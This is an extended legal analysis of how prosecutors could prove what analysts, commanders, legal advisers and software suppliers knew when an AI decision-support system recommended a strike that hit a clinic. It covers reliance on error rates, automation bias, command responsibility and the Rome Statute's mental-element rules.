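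The vagueness of an instruction may also matter more than whether it goes to a machine or a human. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

This research doesn't apply well to the analyst. Lying for a few cents differs greatly from approving a lethal strike, and the participants were instructing a machine, while the analyst was receiving a recommendation from one. The research is more relevant to an officer who tells a system to find more targets without asking how it will find them. Even then, it only gives a prosecutor reason to investigate whether the officer wanted to stay ignorant, and isn't evidence that a particular officer did.

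### Failed checks as evidence

To rebut the reliance defence, a prosecutor therefore needs evidence about this analyst, and much of it will concern checks the analyst failed to make. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but Marta Bo of the Asser Institute explains that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires.

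The analyst had a duty to check, and an easy check would probably have revealed the clinic. People who care about not bombing clinics usually make such checks, so the analyst's failure to do so suggests that they may not have cared, or may not have wanted to know.

Complete trust in the machine would also explain the missing check, which weakens the prosecutor's case. An analyst who never imagines that the system could be wrong has no reason to check anything, so trust could explain a gross failure as easily as a small one. The International Criminal Court has faced a similar problem with indiscriminate attacks. Coco reports that its judges treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent in the cases of the Congolese commanders Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda. The accused must still at least have been aware that civilians were present.

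Investigators need evidence that shows whether an analyst trusted the system or knowingly risked a mistake. The 40-second approval is poor evidence of either. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 90% of analysts who trust the system approve a target within a minute, and so do 90% of those who suspect a mistake but don't care. A quick approval then wouldn't help investigators tell the two apart. A longer review can be more incriminating, because an analyst who looked at the picture for ten minutes had more chance to notice the red cross.

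An ignored warning is better evidence of what the operator believed, especially if the warning was both rare and specific. An analyst could hardly dismiss a warning like "Newer image shows an ambulance bay" out of habit.

How much an analyst's failure to run a check proves depends partly on who decided whether the check was available. Bo notes that systems like those reportedly used in Iran can flag old data and prompt users to verify a target further, for instance with newer imagery. Military planners can also select which data the system uses. If a planner had switched off the prompts, the analyst's failure to respond to them would prove nothing about what the analyst believed, and investigators should ask the planner why they were off.

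Training records can help either side. If the analyst had passed a course on old imagery, they would struggle to claim ignorance of the danger. If nobody had explained the score, the analyst might honestly have taken 87% as near-proof. The Patriot operators' poor training would have helped them in the same way. But even an excellent course proves only general knowledge, and the prosecutor still has to show that the analyst thought of the danger when looking at this building.

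Earlier errors can come closer to proving what the operator believed. Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon they knew had behaved unpredictably. The argument is strongest when the earlier error closely resembles the later one and the accused knew about it. If the system had recommended a school as a target the week before, based on an old photograph, and the analyst had attended the meeting about that error, a court could more readily infer that the analyst saw the same danger in the clinic's file.

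Two analysts could leave identical logs, each showing a 40-second review, and deserve different verdicts. One might have just joined the unit and never seen the system fail, while the other had taught the course on old imagery and reported a similar mistake a month earlier. The short review looks much worse for the second analyst, though the defence could reply that an expert needs less time to recognise a weapons store.

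### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, doubts that any of this is unique to machines. In a 2023 article mainly about autonomous weapons, he accepts that some of their errors will leave no human criminally responsible, but points out that the same is true of some errors by soldiers. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral after honestly mistaking them for Taliban fighters. This is true even if the belief was grossly negligent. Heller therefore thinks the gap in criminal responsibility is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they widen it.

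Heller also argues that inferring knowledge or recklessness from circumstances is a problem throughout criminal law, and that having many people behind a weapon may help a prosecutor, because only one of them needs to have known. The programmer who tested a weapon, for example, may know that it confuses police uniforms with military ones even if an officer does not.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that comparing humans with machines misdescribes how armed forces use AI, since they mostly combine the two. The errors combine as well, because programmers' assumptions shape the system's output, which then shapes the user's choice. Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza suggest that the user may add very little. Bo also questions whether error rates can be compared when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Above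 all, Bo agrees that many mistakes in war already go unpunished but denies that the law has to accept this.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the comparison with soldiers is unavoidable, because it is ethically hard to defend rejecting a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than they do. Heller concedes that nobody can fully reproduce combat in a laboratory, but points to psychological studies of decision-making and extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. The shooting data don't answer Bo's question about choosing targets, because a soldier can mistake an ambulance for a tank and still hit it accurately.

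On decision-support systems, Heller accepts that a vast amount of research supports the existence of automation bias, but argues that the bias matters only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, the danger is that people will ignore it. Coco gives a possible example from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, reportedly in part because of distrust of a computer's assessment. Heller's argument is a good one about whether to use such systems, but it is little help to a criminal court trying the analyst, because the case exists only because the machine was wrong.

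Heller's legal claim about honest mistakes is largely correct for crimes that require intent, knowledge or recklessness, but not for negligence offences, which exist in some national laws. It applies even more clearly to decision support than to autonomous weapons, because the analyst who approves the strike on the clinic makes an ordinary human mistake about a building. If the analyst really had no doubts, there is a responsibility gap, and the same gap would exist if a colleague had recommended the building as a target.

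Inferring a person's state of mind is a general problem of proof, but it may be harder or easier when the accused can cite decades of psychology research and the prosecutor can cite a log.

One person's guilty mind is enough in law, but when many people contribute to a strike, knowledge can be so scattered that none of them has a guilty mind. An analyst may know that an image of a warehouse is old, while an officer in another unit knows that aid groups have been turning warehouses into clinics. A court can't combine what they knew and convict either of them as if that person had known both facts.

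Bo objects to the existing gap on the basis of what the law should be, which doesn't contradict Heller's account of what the law is. Bo expects the mental element for these crimes to shift towards knowledge and risk, with courts asking what harm a user could foresee. If that happened, more analysts in the third row of the table would be guilty, but those in the first row would still go free unless the law also punished negligence.

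Bo's doubts about the comparison are more relevant to whether AI widens the gap, which depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff working by hand approve ten targets a night and get 10% wrong, while staff using a decision-support system approve 60 and get 5% wrong. The system has halved the error rate, but wrong strikes have risen from one a night to three. If all the mistakes are honest, there are three times as many wrong strikes for which nobody is criminally responsible. Heller could fairly reply that the extra strikes might shorten the war, which the error rate doesn't show either.

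Bo also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Devitt fears the same for military operators whose own institutions have put them in impossible positions. The records could make this mistake more likely, because a targeting log may show each of the analyst's clicks to the second but omit the meeting a year earlier where someone decided to make the warning small.

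## Using a known error rate as evidence of knowledge

Suppose someone at the meeting about the warning also showed a slide that put the system's error rate at one target in ten. Nobody there could have known the clinic would be one of the mistakes, but an officer who read the slide and then approved a hundred of the system's recommendations should have expected about ten to be wrong. Whether a prosecutor can call that knowledge depends first on what "one in ten" measures.

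### Four figures that look alike

In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A decision-support system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It therefore flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so about 26% of the 36,700 people on its list are civilians.

An officer could truthfully describe this system as having an error rate of 1% or of 26%. The figures differ so much because the territory has about 32 civilians for every fighter, and even 1% of the civilians is a lot of people.

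| Figure | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged people who are civilians | If the army attacked everyone on the list, how many of the targets would be civilians? | About 26% |
| Share of civilians whom the system flags | How likely is a given civilian to end up on the list? | 1% |
| Score on one target | How strongly does the system rate this person as a fighter? | Differs from person to person |
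| Accuracy on a test sample | How often was the system right about people whose status the testers already knew? | Depends on the sample |

A prosecutor mainly needs the first figure, but a commander may have seen only the last. If the testers had used 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, the same system would have flagged 900 fighters and 10 civilians, so only about 1% of those flagged would have been civilians. A commander who read that test report could sincerely believe that the list was 99% fighters. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because the system classifies 98.7% of the adults in the territory correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would classify 97% correctly.

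The share of civilians on the list can also change during a war without any change to the software. If 20,000 of the fighters left the territory and the army ran the system again, the system would flag 9,000 fighters and the same 9,700 civilians, so civilians would make up about 52% of the list.

Bo warns that accuracy on a sample of data may not carry over to new circumstances, which wars produce constantly. Developers also need to test whether a system recognises people who are protected from attack, but don't always do so. Many states accept that it is hard to train a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting. If a test leaves these people out, its error rate doesn't show how often the system misidentifies them.

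A target's score is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated. A score of 87% is calibrated if 87% of the buildings that receive it are military. Investigators can check this by calculating what share of earlier targets with similar scores turned out to be military, provided that someone verified what those targets were.

Even a calibrated score can badly understate the risk for a particular building. Suppose 100 buildings score 87%, and 13 of them are civilian. Eighty have recent images, and four of those are civilian. The other 20 have old images, and nine of those are civilian. In the example strike, an analyst who knew only the score would know of a 13% risk, but one who had also seen this breakdown would know that the risk was 45% for a building with an old image.

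These figures describe the system's recommendations, some of which people may reject before an attack. If analysts in the invented territory removed half the civilians from the list and none of the fighters, the share of civilians would fall from 26% to about 15%. A prosecutor needs the error rate that remained after the checks on which the accused could reasonably rely. Bystander deaths are separate from this rate, because a missile aimed at a correctly identified fighter can still kill the neighbours. Journalists reported a 10% error rate for Lavender, and anyone who wants to use it in court must first establish whether it measures errors in the recommendations, errors that remained after human checks, or harm to bystanders.

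### One strike and a hundred

Suppose 10% of the targets an army attacks are civilian. If the errors are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of making no errors in *n* strikes is 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of strikes | Chance of no error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10 | About 35% | 1 |
| 100 | About 0.003% | 10 |

In the example strike, the commander approved 60 targets at once. If all 60 had a calibrated score of 87%, about eight would be civilian on average, and the chance that none was civilian would be less than one in 4,000.

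Uncertainty about the error rate makes little difference over a long campaign. If inspectors checked 100 targets and found 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Even at 5%, the chance of 100 strikes without an error is about 0.6%.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more, and it is often wrong. Suppose all hundred targets come from one database, which has a 10% chance of being so outdated that every entry is wrong. Otherwise, every entry is correct. Each strike still carries a 10% risk of error, and the average is still ten errors, but there is a 90% chance of none. A commander who understood this would think it likely that no strike would hit a civilian target.

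That is an extreme case. A more realistic database might produce errors on 5% of targets when it is current and 55% when it is out of date, again with a 10% chance of being out of date. The average risk for each strike is still 10%, but the chance of no error in a hundred strikes is about 0.5%, which is very low but roughly 200 times the chance with independent errors. A shared database therefore defeats the inference of near-certainty only if it causes nearly all the errors.

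Shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared data. Bo gives the example of systems that treat regularly changing one's phone number as one sign of being a combatant. If bombing forced a whole district to replace its phones, such a system might wrongly flag many residents at once.

The first discovered mistake also matters much more when errors share a cause. If errors are independent, learning that the last target was a clinic doesn't change the risk for the next one. But with the more realistic database, one error makes it more likely than not that the data are out of date, and raises the risk for the next strike from 10% to nearly a third. A commander who heard about the first clinic and kept using the same database, knowing that the targets shared it, would have to explain accepting a much higher risk than the original error rate suggests.

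### Near-certainty at the International Criminal Court

The Court now reads Article 30's phrase "will occur in the ordinary course of events" more strictly than it once did. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) notes that in a 2007 decision in the Lubanga case, the judges thought it enough for a suspect to be aware of a risk and accept it. Since 2009, the prevailing reading has required virtual certainty. In the 2014 Katanga judgment, the trial judges held that it must be nearly impossible for the person to foresee that the consequence will not occur.

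A 10% risk on one strike does not come close to that standard, and neither does 26% or even 52%. But an officer who approves a hundred strikes, each with an independent 10% risk, can be 99.997% sure that at least one will hit a civilian target. If the judges considered the series as a whole, that probability would be high enough.

The defence would object that being a civilian is a circumstance that is true or false of each target, so the officer had to be aware that a particular target was a civilian. A prosecutor could answer that the officer was aware of a circumstance about the list, namely that it contained civilians. Greipl adds that an accused person need only foresee the essential course of events leading to a consequence. This gives some support to the argument that the officer need not have known which strike would go wrong.

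Another likely defence is that a learning system is unpredictable, so nobody could have foreseen its mistake. Greipl distinguishes predictability, which is how precisely and consistently people can anticipate a system's effects, from reliability, which is how well it performs its task without failure under stated conditions. A commander may be unable to foresee the error about the clinic but still know roughly how many errors to expect that month, just as an insurer cannot tell which house will burn down but may have a very good idea of how many will.

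Unpredictability becomes a better defence when conditions change. According to Greipl, how well operators can anticipate a system's behaviour depends partly on what they know about its past performance, its training data and the place where they are using it. If an army had moved the system to a different country a week before the strike, the previous year's error rate would be poor evidence of what anyone foresaw there.

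None of this is necessary against someone who wanted to kill civilians, because on the usual view a person who means to cause a result intends it even if success is unlikely. Greipl discusses a stricter reading, under which Article 30 also requires awareness that the result will occur. Under that reading, a soldier who used an erratic weapon to kill a wounded enemy might escape conviction because the weapon could easily have failed. Judges have good reason to avoid this outcome, since it would favor defendants who chose unreliable weapons.

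### Charging the person who approved the series

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons examined the difference between knowledge about a single act and knowledge about a series of acts. A driver who enters a junction aware that the car will probably injure a pedestrian has knowledge about a particular act. A builder who starts a large project may confidently predict that some workers will be hurt, but this is statistical knowledge about the whole activity. Simons defends, with qualifications, the law's tendency to treat the builder as much less culpable than the driver, and often as not culpable at all.

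The arithmetic supports Simons. An army that makes a mistake in 0.5% of its strikes has a 99.3% chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 independent strikes. An army with a 10% error rate reaches about the same chance after 48 strikes. If near-certainty of at least one mistake in a series of strikes were enough for intent, a very careful commander in a long war could be guilty, while a careless one who stopped after a few strikes would not be.

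The result would also depend on how the headquarters divided its work. One officer who approved a hundred targets would be nearly certain of at least one error, but if ten officers approved ten targets each, the chance would be only 65% for each officer. The civilians would be in the same danger either way. A prosecutor might then pursue whoever designed the arrangement, but that person may never have approved a strike.

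One weakness of the comparison with a builder is that builders do not aim at their workers, whereas a commander who approves a list of people to be killed intends each of them to die. Any civilians on the list are targets, even if the commander would have preferred to leave them out. Suppose an officer orders soldiers to shoot everyone in a hall, knowing that ten of the hundred people inside are civilians but not which ten. Few judges would accept that the officer didn't know the order would kill civilians. Greipl makes the related point that when someone fires at a group without aiming at anyone in particular, it does not matter which of them the shots hit.

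An ordinary bombing campaign differs from the hall because staff can examine each target separately and reject the bad ones. This difference helps the defence of a commander whose staff did so, but it helps much less if he approved the whole list with a single click, knowing nobody had checked it. The case for treating the approvals as one act is fairly good for a batch of 60, provided the commander knew the error rate, but weak against a general who authorised the system in January and left other officers to choose targets until June.

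Excessive harm is a possible alternative charge. Rona objects that an attacker who mistakes a civilian target for a military one has weighed no civilian harm, but this is less persuasive when the attacker expected a certain number of such mistakes. Some states, including the United Kingdom, declared when joining Protocol I that they would judge military advantage by the attack as a whole, so they would have little basis to object to judging civilian harm the same way. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the harm was clearly excessive, and people whom the army deliberately targeted do not fit easily under a rule about incidental deaths.

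A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would take a considerable risk with either theory, because Article 22 requires the court to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly. They would also have little precedent to follow. In 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

### When a known risk is reckless

Where recklessness is enough, the prosecutor can charge a single strike and doesn't have to prove that the analyst was nearly certain it would harm civilians. An analyst who knows that 45% of similar buildings whose images are old are civilian has a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, which a general awareness that systems sometimes fail doesn't provide. The question is then whether the analyst had a good reason to take the risk.

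No agreed error rate separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Bo asks whether an autonomous weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at 50% or at 70%, and finds wide disagreement about how much error to tolerate. Article 50 of Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage. The United Kingdom declared that this rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information.

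The law has to tolerate some risk of mistakes, since otherwise nobody could lawfully attack without perfect information. How much risk is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Attacking despite a 13% chance that a building is civilian may be justified if someone is firing rockets from it at a town. The same risk is much harder to justify if the target is a suspected weapons store that will still be there tomorrow.

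The error rate is most useful to a prosecutor when compared with the rate a further check would have achieved. Suppose opening a newer image takes two minutes per target and reduces the risk of error from 13% to 2%. For the batch of 60, two hours of one analyst's time would cut the average number of wrong targets from about eight to about one. A commander who knew this and refused the check without an urgent reason would struggle to deny recklessness.

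Greipl sees merit in letting the International Criminal Court convict people who foresee and accept a risk, because this would require more care from those who use learning systems. Armed forces and developers might then set clearer standards for how predictable and explainable a system must be. The change would also apply to every other crime that uses Article 30's default standard.

### Human error and the incentive not to test

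Commanders have always known that informants lie and analysts misread photographs, so it would be unfair to treat a 10% error rate as proof of guilt only when it comes from software. The same inference should apply to an informant's errors. A commander who knows that an informant was wrong about four of the last ten houses knows of a serious risk, even if no report states the error rate.

In practice, software is more likely than a human source to have a known error rate. Bo points out that in medicine people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from humans. Judges might react similarly, so they should ask what the commander would otherwise have relied on. If the alternative was informants who were wrong 20% of the time, switching to a system that was wrong 10% of the time is evidence of care, at least if the army did not then attack far more targets.

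Using known error rates as evidence may discourage armed forces from measuring them. Suppose that one headquarters tests its system and finds that 10% of the targets are civilian, while another buys the same system and never tests it. If both use the system, the first headquarters' test is evidence against its commander, while the second commander can truthfully claim not to have known the rate. Investigators could measure the rate after a strike, but that wouldn't show what the commander knew beforehand.

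Officers have reasons to test a system as well as reasons to avoid testing it. A good result helps the defence, and a bad one gives the headquarters a chance to fix the system. Officers who already expect a bad result are the most tempted to avoid testing. They may be wilfully blind, but a tight budget or an impatient general would explain the missing test just as well.

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes presuming that commanders were reckless if they authorised a high-risk decision-support system or failed to prevent its use. Commanders could rebut the presumption by showing due diligence, so one who had skipped testing would usually be worse off than one who had tested and responded to the results. This would largely remove the incentive to skip testing. However, the International Criminal Court could not simply adopt the presumption, because Article 67 of the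 Rome Statute protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof or "onus of rebuttal".

National law can more directly punish the failure to test. An American officer who neglected a duty to test the system could be charged with dereliction, and the prosecutor would not need to prove what the officer thought the test would find.

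## Proving knowledge among commanders, lawyers and developers

The analyst and the commander approved the example strike, but other people influenced their decisions. Suppose a general chose the decision-support system, a colonel set its minimum score and introduced batch approval, a legal adviser cleared the list of 60, and an engineer at the supplier designed the small warning. A prosecutor who charges any of them must prove both what that person knew and how they took part in a crime. Several possible charges also depend on someone else's guilt, often the analyst's.

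### Whose attack it was

Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that whoever employs an autonomous weapon performs the attack, even when the system fails and hits something its user never meant to hit. The same is true of a shell that goes astray. Only the user's state of mind remains in dispute. A senior officer's claim that the machine attacked the clinic would be even weaker where AI only supported the decision, because people approved the strike.

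The wording of the charge affects how many of those people count as attackers. Gaeta notes that "directing" an attack, the phrase in several Rome Statute crimes, seems to include every step of the decision, while "launching" or "making" an attack seems to mean only the use of force. A colonel who controlled which targets went forward might therefore have directed attacks, but a general who signed a purchase order two years earlier almost certainly did not.

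Prosecutors need another legal basis for holding the general criminally liable. Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists most of the options, and Coco's 2026 paper examines how they might apply to AI. Article 28 adds command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

| Route | What the accused did | Mental element at the International Criminal Court | Must someone else be guilty? |
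|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetration through another person | Used someone else to carry out the crime | Whatever the crime itself requires, plus awareness of being in control | No |
| Joint perpetration | Made an essential contribution to a common plan | Whatever the crime itself requires, plus awareness that the plan will result in it | The accused must share the plan with someone |
| Ordering | Used authority to have a crime committed | Meant the crime to happen, or knew that it would in the ordinary course of events | Usually |
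| Aiding | Helped someone commit a crime | Acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime | Yes |
| Contributing to a group crime | Contributed to a crime by a group with a common purpose | Meant to contribute, and either aimed to further the group's criminal activity or knew that it intended the crime | Yes |
| Command responsibility | Failed to control forces properly | For military commanders, knew or should have known of the crimes | Yes |

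### Command responsibility, element by element

The prosecutor must first show effective control, which the Court's judges define as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. In the Jean-Pierre Bemba case, they considered factors such as the power to give orders, to discipline or remove people, and to withdraw forces. The general and the colonel might well have that power over the analyst. The legal adviser can object to a target but normally can't give the analyst orders, and the supplier's engineer has no authority over soldiers.

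Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a military commander who knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. In 2009 the judges in Bemba's case read "should have known" as imposing an active duty to find out what one's troops are doing. The customary-law test is whether the superior "had reason to know". The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in 2001 that some information must have been available to put the superior on notice, and that neglecting to look for it was not enough. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that produced the study of customary law, is stricter and warns that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can also be responsible.

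Suspecting that some buildings were clinics, analysts approved strikes on them anyway, and officers complained in a report that a general left unread on his desk. Under these tests, that general had reason to know. A general who never set up a way for such complaints to reach headquarters might meet the "should have known" test, but probably not the tribunal's. A civilian superior is harder to convict at the Court because, as Spadaro (2023) explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, the prosecutor must show that the superior knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated crimes.

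Under every version of the test, the superior's knowledge must concern crimes. A general who sees a slide showing that one target in ten is wrong learns about mistakes, and honest mistakes are not war crimes. A message saying that night-shift staff click through warnings they believe are correct is much better evidence, because those staff may be knowingly putting civilians at risk.

The superior must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. Spadaro draws several from the case law and applies them to autonomous weapons, and they suit decision support just as well:

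- training operators in how the system works and how it fails
- demanding reports on attacks made with it
- limiting where and when people may use it
- ordering its withdrawal until engineers have fixed a known fault.

Judges are supposed to assess what a commander could have done at the time. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals chamber overturned Bemba's conviction by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. That argument would be weaker for a general who could have changed a setting on the AI system from headquarters. Punishing the analyst afterwards would not excuse a general who could have prevented the crime, according to tribunal decisions collected by the Case Matrix Network.

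Finally, Article 28 requires the crimes to be "a result of" the failure to exercise control properly. The Yugoslavia tribunal did not require a causal link between the failure to prevent a crime and the crime itself. Coco reports that lawyers still dispute whether the International Criminal Court requires one. If it does, the prosecutor will need evidence that training or a different setting would have changed what happened to the clinic.

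### When the operator is innocent

The largest obstacle is that Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst and everyone else under the general honestly believed the clinic was a weapons store, none of them committed a war crime that requires intent or recklessness, so the general is not liable under that article, however badly he supervised them.

This problem predates AI. In 2008 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander at Srebrenica, partly because the trial judges had never established that the only subordinate they identified as culpable was criminally responsible.

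Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, take a more flexible view, according to Spadaro. They note that a superior can be liable even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as a mental disorder. They infer that the harmful act is enough, so a machine could supply it without a guilty mind. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. Spadaro's argument is better, and it also applies to the honest analyst, whose mistake about whether the building was a clinic means that an element of the crime is missing, whereas an excuse lets someone off even though the elements are present.

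The leniency of "should have known" is therefore misleading. It lowers what the prosecutor must prove about the general, but not what must be proved about the analyst:

- If the analyst was honestly mistaken, command responsibility fails under both the Rome Statute and Protocol I.
- If the analyst was reckless, it could succeed under Protocol I as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it, but probably not at the International Criminal Court.
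- If the analyst knew that the building was a clinic, it could succeed under either.

Spadaro argues that the first malfunction may leave nobody criminally responsible, but it puts both the operator and the superior on notice about future attacks. This depends on both of them learning of the malfunction. If a general learns that a malfunction led to the bombing of a clinic and keeps this from the analysts, the next analyst to make the same error is also innocent, and command responsibility fails again because of the general's concealment. A prosecutor would then have to charge the general for his own part in the attack.

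### Routes that survive an innocent operator

If the colonel knows that the building is a clinic, deletes the database note identifying it as one, and lets the analyst approve the strike in good faith, the analyst's innocence is no defence for the colonel. Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime through somebody else "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco doubts that this rule fits autonomous weapons, because a machine is not "another person". The objection doesn't apply to decision support, because there an officer can deceive a human analyst. The prosecutor would look for the database's edit history and proof that the colonel had read the note.

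Even so, convicting the colonel requires proof of the full mental element of the crime. A colonel who sets a low minimum score can know that it will let in more mistakes without knowing that this building is a clinic, and the argument that a long series of strikes makes some errors nearly certain is untested. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of "wilfully", a colonel who concealed a serious and unjustified risk from the analysts would be much more likely to be convicted.

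A person can also commit a crime by failing to act. Coco gives the example of a user who realises a system is producing unlawful results, has a duty to stop it, and deliberately doesn't. In the invented log, the commander approves the strike at 02:41 and the missile hits at 03:20. If the colonel learned at 03:00 that the target was a clinic, had the authority to call off the attack and stayed silent, the case would no longer depend on what the analyst thought. But the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, so the defence would contest the charge.

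Joint perpetration suits deliberate cooperation. In Coco's example, a data analyst hides a system's false positives, a software engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorises the strike. Each makes an essential contribution, one without which the plan would fail. In ordinary procurement, the people who buy, install and use a targeting system share a plan to fight a war, but a prosecutor must prove that they shared a plan virtually certain to lead to a crime.

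Some scholars have tried to avoid that difficulty with an extended form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal. This form makes members of a criminal plan liable for further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan. Coco is unpersuaded because someone must still have committed the further crime with the necessary mental element. The Rome Statute doesn't include the doctrine, and the court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia held that customary law had not recognised the extended form by 1975.

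Written orders are easier to prove, but most orders about AI will concern speed or procedure. Scharf and Bazzy cite an Israeli intelligence officer who described pressure to "bring us more targets". Such an order may be reckless, but it isn't in itself an order to attack civilians. An order not to open newer images of medical buildings would be far more incriminating. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, it was enough that the person giving the order knew of a substantial likelihood that carrying it out would involve a crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute also requires that the crime "in fact occurs or is attempted", which is again difficult to show if the analyst is innocent. Coco notes that the scholar Kai Ambos would treat ordering as a kind of perpetration through another person, in which case the analyst's innocence would matter less.

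### Could courts treat software as a subordinate?

Scharf and Bazzy argue that courts could close these gaps by interpreting existing law flexibly, without new treaties. Courts would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate". Its commanders would have to "train" it, through design and testing, and intervene when it went wrong, but any discipline would apply to people rather than the system. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders, because each has authority over some part of the system. Courts would also treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contributed to its use could be accessories.

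Their command-responsibility argument is hard to fit into Article 28, which covers crimes "committed by forces". Scharf and Bazzy accept that the software has no intent, and without intent it hasn't committed the crime for which its commander would be responsible. Calling a procurement officer a commander also doesn't give that officer control over any soldiers. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Judges might decide that this rule applies only to crimes and not to forms of participation, but they would still have to reconcile the argument with the wording of Article 28.

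Scharf and Bazzy rely on Germain Katanga's 2014 conviction in their analysis of accessories. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal in a massacre in the Congolese village of Bogoro, but the judges convicted him of contributing to the crimes of a group, partly by helping to supply its weapons. On Scharf and Bazzy's reading, Katanga's awareness that crimes were likely was enough, and the same reasoning could apply to a developer who foresaw a substantial risk of unlawful harm.

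The Katanga judgment doesn't support that step. The judges found that Katanga knew the militia he helped meant to attack civilians, which is more than foreseeing that fighters trying to obey the law might make mistakes. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, disagrees with Scharf and Bazzy and reads the judgment as a refusal to base liability on foreseeability or accepted risk. That reading fits the near-certainty test that the same judges adopted. Scharf and Bazzy go further when they suggest that accessory liability may extend to people who "should have known" what their contributions enabled, but Article 25 contains no such test for accessories.

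Courts could adopt part of the proposal now. Existing law already makes commanders liable for failing to stop analysts who knowingly misuse a system, and suppliers liable for knowingly equipping a group that intends to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy also hope to remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. Punishing people for risks they should have foreseen would help, but legislators would have to make that change, at least for the International Criminal Court.

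### What the legal adviser knew

The legal adviser in the example strike cleared 60 targets at once. The most important document is the file as it reached the adviser, because a lawyer who received only a score and the words "weapons store" had little reason to suspect that the target was a clinic. Drafts, margin notes, requests for more information, or an email asking for a more helpful opinion can show that the adviser did suspect it.

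If the adviser recognised the clinic and cleared the strike anyway, and the commander also knew the target was a clinic, the adviser may have aided the commander's crime. If the commander relied honestly on the clearance, there is no crime to aid. The prosecutor would then have to argue that the adviser used the commander as an innocent instrument, which is difficult to sustain when the commander was free to ignore the advice.

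Legal advice can also protect the person who receives it. If an adviser said that analysts had checked the building, that supports a claim of mistake of fact. But a person who was told that bombing clinics was lawful can claim only a mistake about the law, which is generally no excuse. Investigators therefore need the text of the advice, which the armed force may try to withhold as confidential.

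### What developers and suppliers knew

Gaeta raises a difficulty that comes before the question of a developer's state of mind. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in mind. This is a strong objection to charging a programmer as the attacker. It is weaker against a charge of aiding, because it is the crime itself that must be connected to the conflict, and tribunals have accepted that help can be given far from the crime and long before it. It is weaker still when the supplier's engineers update the system during the war.

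What a supplier knew can mean at least three things, and each leaves different evidence.

| What the supplier knew | Documents that could show it | What they would prove |
|---|---|---|
| The system had a particular defect | Test results, bug reports, user complaints, emails about delaying a repair | Awareness of a risk of error, but not that anyone was committing crimes |
| A customer was using it unlawfully | Requests to remove safeguards, support calls about particular strikes, notes of meetings, warnings from staff | Possibly knowledge of the customer's crimes |
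| The customer was an armed force | The contract, sales material | Very little, since armed forces can use such systems lawfully |

Suppose the engineer knows that the system often mistakes clinics for weapons stores when the images are old. If the supplier hides this from the armed force, the analysts who rely on the system are innocent, so there is no crime to aid. If the supplier discloses it and the analysts proceed with attacks anyway, those attacks may be crimes, but the supplier can say it gave a proper warning. The engineer who hides the defect has behaved worse, yet is harder to charge as an accessory. A prosecutor could instead charge the engineer as a perpetrator acting through the innocent analysts, but would have to prove that the engineer intended attacks on civilians or at least, under Protocol I, consciously accepted that risk.

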